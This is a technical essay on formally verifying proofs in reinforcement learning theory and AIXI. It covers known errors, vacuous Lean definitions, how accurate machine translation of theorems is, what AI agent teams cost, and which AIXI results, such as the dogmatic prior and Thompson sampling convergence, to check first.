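The faulty step is valid for finite processes because a policy can choose separately in each state, so a policy that takes the best action in every state does as well as possible everywhere. Puterman's proof of this comes much later in the book, under assumptions that he does not mention at the faulty step. The later proof doesn't depend on that step, so the argument is not circular. Chevallier and Fleuriot moved the later proof to the front, and the theorem still held.

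The Isabelle theorem on value iteration also needed an added hypothesis, that the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than 0. Value iteration improves its estimates until two successive ones differ by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0$, the estimates are exact after one step, but the formula divides by zero. Isabelle defines the result as 0, and since no distance is less than 0, the formal algorithm would never stop.

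### How often the theorem survives

Zhang's *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* lists errors in published convergence proofs that people found without a proof assistant. One of the major results in a 2012 paper on actor-critic learning by Degris, White and Sutton is entirely wrong, according to the paper's erratum. Wan and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an earlier paper had only a "pseudoproof" of the main result that they went on to prove. The second edition of Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation fixes a major gap in the first.

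Zhang knows of no earlier work in reinforcement learning theory that checks all the measurability conditions its proofs need. He also expects that some results about infinite state spaces in other papers will need further assumptions. Measurability has already caused an error in statistical learning theory. A Lean library for that field, the *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, includes a result about Borel and analytic sets that corrects a 2024 paper by Krapp and Wirth.

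Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, reports another omitted hypothesis. EconCSLib is a library of papers in economics and computation, formalized in Lean by AI agents under human supervision. One of Garg's own papers stated a strict inequality without mentioning that certain success probabilities must be bounded away from 0 and 1, which the formal proof needed as an explicit assumption.

The table sorts some of these errors, along with one from the literature on AIXI, by kind.

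| Kind of error | Example | What happened to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis | Ratio of predicted to true probability | True for the symbols that occur |
| Dropped hypothesis | Strict inequality in Garg's paper | True with the assumption added |
| Order of quantifiers | One policy for all states | True for finite processes |
| Boundary index | The only optimal action within a finite lifetime | True if a reward remains to be earned |
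| "With probability 1" read as "on every random sequence" | Convergence of Solomonoff's predictor | False for some universal mixtures |
| False lemma | Milovanov's Lemma 5 | True, but some additional bounds changed |

These sources describe problems in nine books and papers, not counting the slips about AIXI and the unspecified error in the 2024 paper. In five of them, the main theorem holds but needed a correct proof: Milovanov's convergence theorem, the 2014 theorem on random strings, Puterman's result on optimal policies (in the finite case), Wan and colleagues' result, and Borkar's result. In three others, the result had to be stated differently, and a major result in the 2012 paper was wrong. Formalization exposed five of the nine problems, and human readers found the other four.

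This sample probably overstates how often theorems pass machine-checking. Formalizers tend to choose theorems they expect to be true, and they may not publish projects that fail. A largely sound argument can lead to a false statement, as in the convergence theorem for Thompson sampling, whose proof works only at the steps where the agent draws an environment.

### A definition that every policy satisfies

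A bad definition can weaken a theorem until nothing is left of it, and a proof assistant will still accept the proof. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to 0. A formalizer might try to express "with probability 1" by considering only histories that have positive probability:

```lean
def StronglyOptimalBad (M : Set Environment) (π : Policy) : Prop :=
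  ∀ μ ∈ M, ∀ ω, 0 < law μ π {ω} →
    Tendsto (fun t => gap μ π (ω.take t)) atTop (𝓝 0)

theorem alwaysLeft_passes :
    StronglyOptimalBad {nu1, nu2} alwaysLeft := by
  sorry
```

The definition places no requirement on an agent that always pulls left in the bandit example, though it seems reasonable. Every infinite history then has probability 0, so the condition `0 < law μ π {ω}` is never true. The theorem therefore holds vacuously, and a few lines of Lean can replace the `sorry`, even though always pulling left is far from optimal in $\nu_1$.

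Tests on simple examples might not reveal the problem. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, a single history has probability 1, and the definition gives the right answer. Printing the axioms that the proof depends on doesn't help either, because the proof is complete and uses no suspicious axioms.

One safeguard is to prove that the definition excludes a policy that it ought to exclude:

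```lean
theorem alwaysLeft_fails :
    ¬ StronglyOptimal {nu1, nu2} alwaysLeft := by
  sorry
```

This is provable for the correct definition and false for the bad one.

A theorem can also be vacuous because its hypotheses can't all hold at once. Suppose a theorem about Thompson sampling allowed an uncountable class of environments but required a prior that gives each environment positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. No such prior exists for an uncountable class, so the theorem would be vacuously true for those classes. A formalizer can guard against this by constructing an example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

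The text around a checked theorem can be wrong too. Chevallier and Fleuriot describe a contraction in prose as a map that does not increase distances. The map $x \mapsto x + 1$ on the real numbers fits that description but has no fixed point, so that description would not support their argument. Their Isabelle theorem correctly requires the map to multiply distances by at most $\gamma < 1$. They also report that the paper on CertRL, the Coq project on planning algorithms, claims a proof that policy iteration reaches an optimal policy in finitely many steps, but that they could not find this proof in the project's Coq files.

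Readers of an accurate headline can still overestimate what the formal theorem covers. For data from a Markov chain, Zhang's theorem on Q-learning requires the step size at time $t$ to be $(t+2)^{-\nu}$ with $\nu$ strictly between ⅔ and 1. He states this limit and attributes it to his method of proof. But someone who reads only that Lean has verified the convergence of Q-learning might assume that the result covers step sizes proportional to $1/t$, a standard choice.

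### Keeping account of assumptions

Aumann's agreement theorem is an example of how a proof assistant can help track assumptions. Suppose Ann and Bob start from the same prior and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then by the theorem these probabilities are equal.

Ann's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and she can tell which cell she is in but not which state. Bob's information divides the states into different cells. Let $C$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge. It consists of whole cells for both of them. If Ann's probability for the event $E$ is $p$ in each of her cells within $C$, then averaging over those cells gives $P(E \cap C) = p\,P(C)$. If Bob's probability is $q$, the same argument gives $P(E \cap C) = q\,P(C)$.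 Dividing by $P(C)$ gives $p = q$.

The proof uses the same $P$ for both people, so it needs a common prior. If two bandit players have seen no data, and one gives $\nu_1$ a prior weight of 0.5 while the other gives it 0.1, they can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. The proof also needs $P(C) > 0$, which an informal statement might omit.

Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* is a code repository for a study that formalizes this theorem in Lean under the heading of "assumption accounting". It contains the input the company gave its automated prover, the prover's output and a version cleaned up by hand, so readers can compare what the prover was given to prove with the final theorem.

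In Lean, every hypothesis must appear in the theorem's statement or in a definition the statement uses. Deleting one and recompiling shows whether the proof needs it. The result still requires interpretation, since Lean's default values can make a hypothesis unnecessary. For example, Mathlib sets every probability conditional on an event of probability 0 to 0. If $P(C) = 0$, Ann's and Bob's probabilities are then both 0, so they agree. The assumption $P(C) > 0$ is therefore unnecessary in Lean, but only because of how Mathlib handles division by zero.

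### How faithfully machines translate

AI systems now write many formal statements as well as proofs. In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models could prove statements that were already formal, but could not yet translate theorems from prose reliably and precisely. According to Garg, models became good enough in early 2026 for nontrivial verification of research papers. Formalizing one paper used just under a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. By June, his library contained 11 complete papers and three partial ones.

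Translation accuracy is hard to measure, partly because the reference answers contain errors. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) cite audits of two widely used collections of formal statements written by people. In ProofNet, 118 of 371 statements (31.8%) were wrong, and in PutnamBench, at least 58 of 672 (8.6%) were. For definitions, where an error can make a whole theory vacuous, they found only one dedicated benchmark, with 86 items.

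Another approach is to try to prove a machine's translation equivalent to a trusted one. This works only if the prover is weak, because any two true statements are provably equivalent. For example, the theorem that Inq is strongly optimal for a bounded horizon is true under both the correct definition and the vacuous one, so a strong enough prover could derive each version from the other and report a match. Detecting the difference would require comparing the definitions themselves, for every class and every policy.

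A checker called BEq+ avoids most of this problem by allowing only a few simple proof methods. When it accepts two statements as equivalent, it is right 98.0% of the time, but it accepts only 48.3% of the pairs that are equivalent. It can still wrongly accept a pair if both statements are easy to prove separately. For example, Min and colleagues point out that it would accept $n \times 1 = n$ as a translation of $n + 0 = n$.

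Garg has one language model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compare the result with the original. Both steps use the same kind of AI agent that wrote the Lean code, so all three agents may make the same mistake. This method could also miss the vacuous definition of strong optimality. Translated back accurately, the definition would require the gap to tend to 0 on every infinite history that has positive probability, which sounds much like the original.

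People therefore do the final check in Garg's project. Each paper has a short file with its definitions and theorem statements but no proofs, and a web page shows every formal statement next to the original. Reviewers need to know Lean well enough to notice a subtle difference, and Garg calls this review the main bottleneck. Seven of the 11 papers are his own, so he knows what their theorems were supposed to mean.

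## Which results to check first

Six results are natural candidates for a first project: the Pareto optimality of every policy, the dogmatic prior, the indifference prior, the regret theorem with its Lemma 12, the impossibility of strong asymptotic optimality for deterministic policies, and the convergence of Thompson sampling. We can rank them by how hard a formal proof would be with the existing libraries, how likely it is that an error remains undiscovered, how much other work depends on the result, and how much of the groundwork could be reused.

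The amount of work depends heavily on how a formalizer states the theorems. Leike and Hutter use universal Turing machines in their results about bad priors. No library seems to connect those machines to agents yet, but the theorems don't require them.

### Bad priors without Turing machines

Here the environments form any countable class, and a prior assigns them positive weights that sum to 1. Two operations on environments replace the altered machines of the printed proofs. *Punishing* copies an environment so that the copy behaves like the original while the agent follows a given deterministic policy $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever from the first deviation onward. *Relabelling* copies an environment so that the copy shifts the agent's actions by a fixed mask during the first $m$ steps. With two actions, it swaps them at the steps the mask selects.

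The construction of the dogmatic prior in Leike's thesis carries over if the class contains the punishing copy of each of its members. The construction leaves a fraction $\varepsilon < 1$ of each environment's weight in place and moves the rest to that environment's punishing copy. Neither the policy $\pi$ nor $\varepsilon$ has to be computable.

The indifference prior requires an agent lifetime of $m$ steps and a class that contains every relabelled copy of its members. It splits each environment's weight equally among its copies, one for each mask. In the two-armed bandit with a lifetime of one step and a weight of 0.1 on $\nu_1$, the enlarged class contains the original two environments and a copy of each with the levers swapped. Either lever then has an expected reward of $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.26 = 0.38$. The masks don't have to be encoded as bits, so three actions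 are no harder to handle than two.

The printed proofs also need a lemma that mixing a universal mixture with another environment gives a universal mixture. Here the lemma is immediate, because moving some of the weight to one member of the class still leaves a prior. The class has to be closed under mixing only when a mixture must itself be a member, as in the 2015 proof of the dogmatic prior. Leike and colleagues also need this when they argue that Thompson sampling can have nearly maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence. They give the mixture $\xi$ itself a prior weight close to 1, and that weight never changes, so the agent draws $\xi$ almost every time and follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Closure under mixing two members at a time would not be enough for either argument, because $\xi$ has infinitely many components.

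| Result | What its proof requires of the class |
|---|---|
| Every policy is Pareto optimal | Contains the separating environments |
| Dogmatic prior | Closed under punishing deviations from $\pi$ |
| Indifference prior | Closed under relabelling the first $m$ actions |
| No deterministic policy is strongly optimal | Contains one simple environment and a list of altered versions |
| Regret theorem | Nothing, since it concerns a single environment |
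| Thompson sampling | Contains the true environment |

For the impossibility theorem, the class can consist of the environment where "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, plus one environment for each step $T$, in which a long enough run of downs after $T$ leads to a reward of 1. The abstract version doesn't need the 2011 paper's assumption that the discount is computable.

With the earlier definitions, the dogmatic prior theorem could read:

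```lean
theorem dogmatic_prior
    (M : Set Environment) (π : DetPolicy)
    (hM : ∀ ν ∈ M, punish π ν ∈ M)
    (w : PositivePrior M) (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    ∃ w' : PositivePrior M, ∀ h : History,
      Consistent h π → 0 < prob (mixture w) h →
      ε < value (mixture w) π h →
        ∀ a : Action, OptimalAction (mixture w') h a ↔ a = π h := by
  sorry
```

Here `prob ν h` is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h, given the actions. The condition that it be positive is new. It is needed because a mixture over a small class, unlike a universal mixture, may give some histories probability zero, and its predictions after those histories are arbitrary. The statement need not assume that M is countable, because positive weights with a finite sum exist only on a countable class. Defining `punish` requires a percept with reward 0.

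Stating the closure condition also corrects Leike and Hutter's claim that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent is susceptible to dogmatic priors if one may reweight it freely. The claim is false for the class $\{\nu_1, \nu_2\}$. After enough losses on the right lever, $\nu_1$ has almost no posterior weight whatever the prior was, and the agent goes left. If the class also contains the two punishing copies, some priors keep the agent on the right lever forever. Leike and Hutter mention one exception, ergodic Markov decision processes with an unbounded effective horizon. The punishing copy of such a process is not in that class, because an agent can never leave a permanent hell.

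### What the abstract versions leave out

An abstract theorem does not apply to AIXI until someone proves that AIXI's class has the required properties. On paper this is routine.

In Lean, the definition of the environment class should require that a program can approximate the probability of the whole percept sequence from below. The libraries describe an environment by its next-percept probabilities, so a formalizer might put the requirement on each of those instead, which would make the class too small. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in a footnote to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the conditional probabilities of a lower semicomputable semimeasure may not be lower semicomputable, and that the universal distribution over sequences is an example. A conditional probability is a ratio, and as the estimate of its denominator rises, the estimate of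 the ratio can fall. Punishing (for a computable policy) and relabelling both preserve the requirement on whole sequences.

The abstract version also loses the connection to program length. Its priors are just lists of weights, so it can't be used to state the result that a five-bit compiler is enough to make a prior dogmatic, or to answer the objection that no reasonable machine has such weights.

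The Lean project for *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has a similar gap. The paper's appendix on formal proofs reports no missing proofs and no custom axioms, but it lists what remains to be formalized, including the standard representation of oracle machines. Printing the axioms would not reveal such a gap, because every theorem in the project has a complete proof. It has to be listed by hand, and a project on AIXI should do the same for its closure properties.

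Finite-state environments with rational probabilities would be a useful intermediate step. There are countably many, and they include the separating environments. They stay finite-state when we mix two of them with rational weights, relabel a fixed number of actions, or punish deviations from a policy that a finite automaton can carry out, such as "always pull right". With geometric discounting, they also include the environments for the impossibility theorem. For a discount factor of 0.9, three downs in a row are enough to unlock the reward. Before defining a Turing machine, a formalizer could therefore apply every negative theorem on the list to a class that people study for its own sake.

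### Rating the candidates

The ratings below assume the abstract statements. The rows are in the order in which the results seem most worth checking.

| Result | Cost | Chance of a remaining fault | What rests on it | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic prior, with corollaries | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Thompson sampling | High | High | High | High |
| Regret theorem and Lemma 12 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
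| Every policy is Pareto optimal | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| No deterministic policy is strongly optimal | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Indifference prior | Low | Low | Low | Low |

**Dogmatic prior.** The proof needs probabilities of finite histories, value as an infinite sum, and the lemma that the value in a mixture is a posterior-weighted average, but not a probability measure on infinite histories. The theorem is a few lines of algebra and unlikely to be wrong, but one of its corollaries was off by one step, so the risk is not low. The result that AIXI can score near the bottom of an intelligence test and the case against an invariance theorem for AIXI both depend on the theorem. Every later theorem about a Bayesian agent would reuse the mixtures and posteriors.

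Thompson sampling would take the most work of the candidates because it needs infinite histories, merging of predictions and several facts about martingales. The existing bandit library covers only part of the setting. Degenne and Rauber's contents page in *LeanBandits* lists three algorithms, none of them Thompson sampling. The printed theorem fails between draws in a class of two environments. The corrected theorem, which covers only the draws, and the counterexample have both had far fewer readers than the original proof, so they need checking too. The claims about regret and players approaching a Nash equilibrium cite the printed version. The groundwork would carry over to BayesExp and Inq.

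**Regret theorem.** Lemma 12 is about plain sequences of numbers, and a student who had never heard of AIXI could formalize it. Its main estimate comes from the assumption that the discount weights never increase, which gives $\Gamma_t \le n\gamma_t + \Gamma_{t+n}$ for every $n$. Setting $n = H_t(\varepsilon)$ makes the last term at most $\varepsilon\,\Gamma_t$, so

$$\frac{\Gamma_t}{\gamma_t} \le \frac{H_t(\varepsilon)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

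This works with either published definition of the horizon. The rest of the theorem can be proved by considering each step's expected reward separately, without limit theorems from probability. According to Leike and colleagues, the lemma essentially follows a 2006 proof by Hutter, so the argument has been written up twice. Its known errors are minor, but few other proofs would use it.

The Pareto optimality theorem is probably the easiest theorem about agents on the list to machine-check. The corollaries of the dogmatic prior can reuse the Pareto lemma on policies that agree for the first $k$ steps. The repaired proof for stochastic policies is short enough to check by hand, so an undetected error is unlikely.

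**Strong optimality.** A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces exactly one history, so the proof needs no probability. The risk is medium because the 2011 paper has a misprinted environment in a neighbouring proof and a computability assumption that is too weak. A formal statement would keep the word "deterministic", which later papers dropped.

**Indifference prior.** This theorem is a lower priority because it covers only agents with a finite lifetime, few other results use it, and the dogmatic prior already shows that the choice of prior can be disastrous.

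### What agent teams have done to the cost

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The model was internal and had no public price, but it was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Even at the newer Fable 5.2's lower price of $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), the output alone would have cost about $240,000. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November a team of 1,000 agents formalized the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with a third of the tokens and a proof one-seventh as long.

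Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that formalizing the classification of finite simple groups took 24 days and 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors it exposed were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. For one theorem, the team had to replace a faulty argument with a different one. The work also involved human labour, since Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

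Both projects are far larger than anything about AIXI. A more useful comparison is *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), in which agents formalized a 500-page book on algebraic combinatorics in a week. This cost around $100,000, or about $300 for each of 340 target theorems and definitions. The paper on bad priors has 16 numbered definitions, lemmas, theorems and corollaries, and the one on Thompson sampling has 11. At $300 each, formalizing all 27 would cost about $8,100.

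That figure is probably too low. Gloeckle and colleagues chose a book with complete proofs whose prerequisites were already in Mathlib, while the Thompson sampling paper cites the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which Mathlib seems to lack. Several of these results are also false as printed, and no amount of computing will prove them. But even at five times the price, money would not be a reason to choose one theorem over another.

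A small team may be enough to formalize the AIXI papers. Gloeckle and colleagues first had one agent write all the definitions and statements and a separate agent prove each theorem. This setup could not handle a whole book, but it worked for simple preprints, which are about the same size as the AIXI papers. Anthropic's staff also formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem (every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes) in three days on three personal subscriptions.

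The Fermat projects started with a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that was already in Mathlib, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved that statement. In the November run, the agents also received the definitions, a list of 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas. But no library has a trusted statement of what it means for AIXI to be optimal, so someone has to write one and a person has to read it.

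Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that reading at a few dozen lines of definitions and statements per publication. Because this reading is now the scarce part of the work, effort counts for less in the ranking and reuse counts for more. A definition that a careful person has read once can support many theorems.

### Whether AIXI matters for safety

How much these theorems matter also depends on whether AIXI is a good model of anything people will build. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organization, calls it the leading mathematical model of artificial superintelligence. The organization objects that textbook reinforcement learning assumes away catastrophic traps, although the central problem of alignment depends on how an agent generalizes around them. The theory of AIXI allows traps and is still precise enough for proofs. AIXI Labs wants to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and then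 test them on agents built from language models, drawing on Michael Cohen's work on conservative variants.

It also puts forward the view that agents that keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but acknowledges that this claim needs more rigour. Its open questions include how limits on computation interact with the preference for simple hypotheses, and how an ideal predictor should turn the universal mixture into a probability measure. Cole Wyeth provisionally holds the more modest view that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

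A commenter replying to the announcement accepts that one can plausibly define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that systems trained by popular methods form such a sequence. AIXI maximizes a given reward, whereas developers use reward to bring about behaviour they want. At present they combine pretraining with episodic reinforcement learning, where the result is fairly easy to judge. The commenter expects any successor to this method to catch on only if it still conveys what developers want. On this view, theorists should study assistance games, in which the agent must work out what a person wants.

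With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI imitates any computable deterministic policy as closely as one likes. In that sense, nearly every system is already close to some version of AIXI, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. Claiming or denying that a system "converges to AIXI" therefore means very little until someone specifies which priors count. The six theorems all take the reward as given, so they don't help with the commenter's point about reward as a signal.

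The claim that precise work on AIXI can correct informal beliefs about it is better supported. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of forum posts, proposes making the complaints about AIXI rigorous. Wyeth and Hutter did this for a variant that predicts both its own actions and its percepts from a single universal distribution. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this variant fails. In an environment where each percept copies the last action, there is a sequence of actions on which the variant never becomes reliably confident of the next percept, but the agent may never choose those actions. If the distribution is rescaled so that no probability is missing, the variant learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. The answer therefore depended on how missing probability is handled, a convention that a reader of an informal argument would hardly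 notice.

Thompson sampling, the regret theorem and the abstract version of the dogmatic prior apply to Bayesian learners over any suitable class, so they would still be interesting if AIXI turned out to be a poor model of real systems.

### Easy theorems first, or the one likeliest to need repair

The usual advice would be to start with the easy negative theorems. They are short, and an error in a basic definition is easier to fix before a long proof depends on it.

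Theorems of the form "every policy passes" are poor tests of a definition. Suppose a mistake made every value 0. Every policy would then be Pareto optimal and would be optimal under every prior, so both theorems would become easier to prove. The dogmatic prior theorem would still hold, because it applies only where the value exceeds $\varepsilon$. Its corollary for finite lifetimes would fail, because it concludes that exactly one action is optimal. The impossibility theorem would not expose the vacuous definition of strong optimality, because that definition goes wrong only when something is random.

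The reason to start with Thompson sampling is that a check is most useful where it is likely to change something. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem learned nothing about mathematics from the AI proof. Everyone already believed that theorem, but a formal proof about Thompson sampling would change which results people can cite. It would also require definitions that cover stochastic policies and infinite histories from the start, whereas a project that began with deterministic policies might have to rewrite its foundations later.

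If a team of agents gets stuck on a proof, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a bad definition, a gap in the argument or a false statement. Giving the agents both the printed theorem and its negation for the class of two environments would help them detect a false statement.

The better plan is to start by writing the definitions that Thompson sampling needs and testing them on the dogmatic prior. The bandit with its two punishing copies is a class of four environments, so its values can be calculated by hand and compared with the values proved in Lean. This test should include the finite-lifetime corollary. Thompson sampling should come next, beginning with the counterexample, because the counterexample determines which theorem is worth proving. Lemma 12 uses none of the agent definitions except the discount, so someone else can prove it at any time. Pareto optimality and the impossibility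 theorem can follow in either order, and the indifference prior can wait until somebody needs it.
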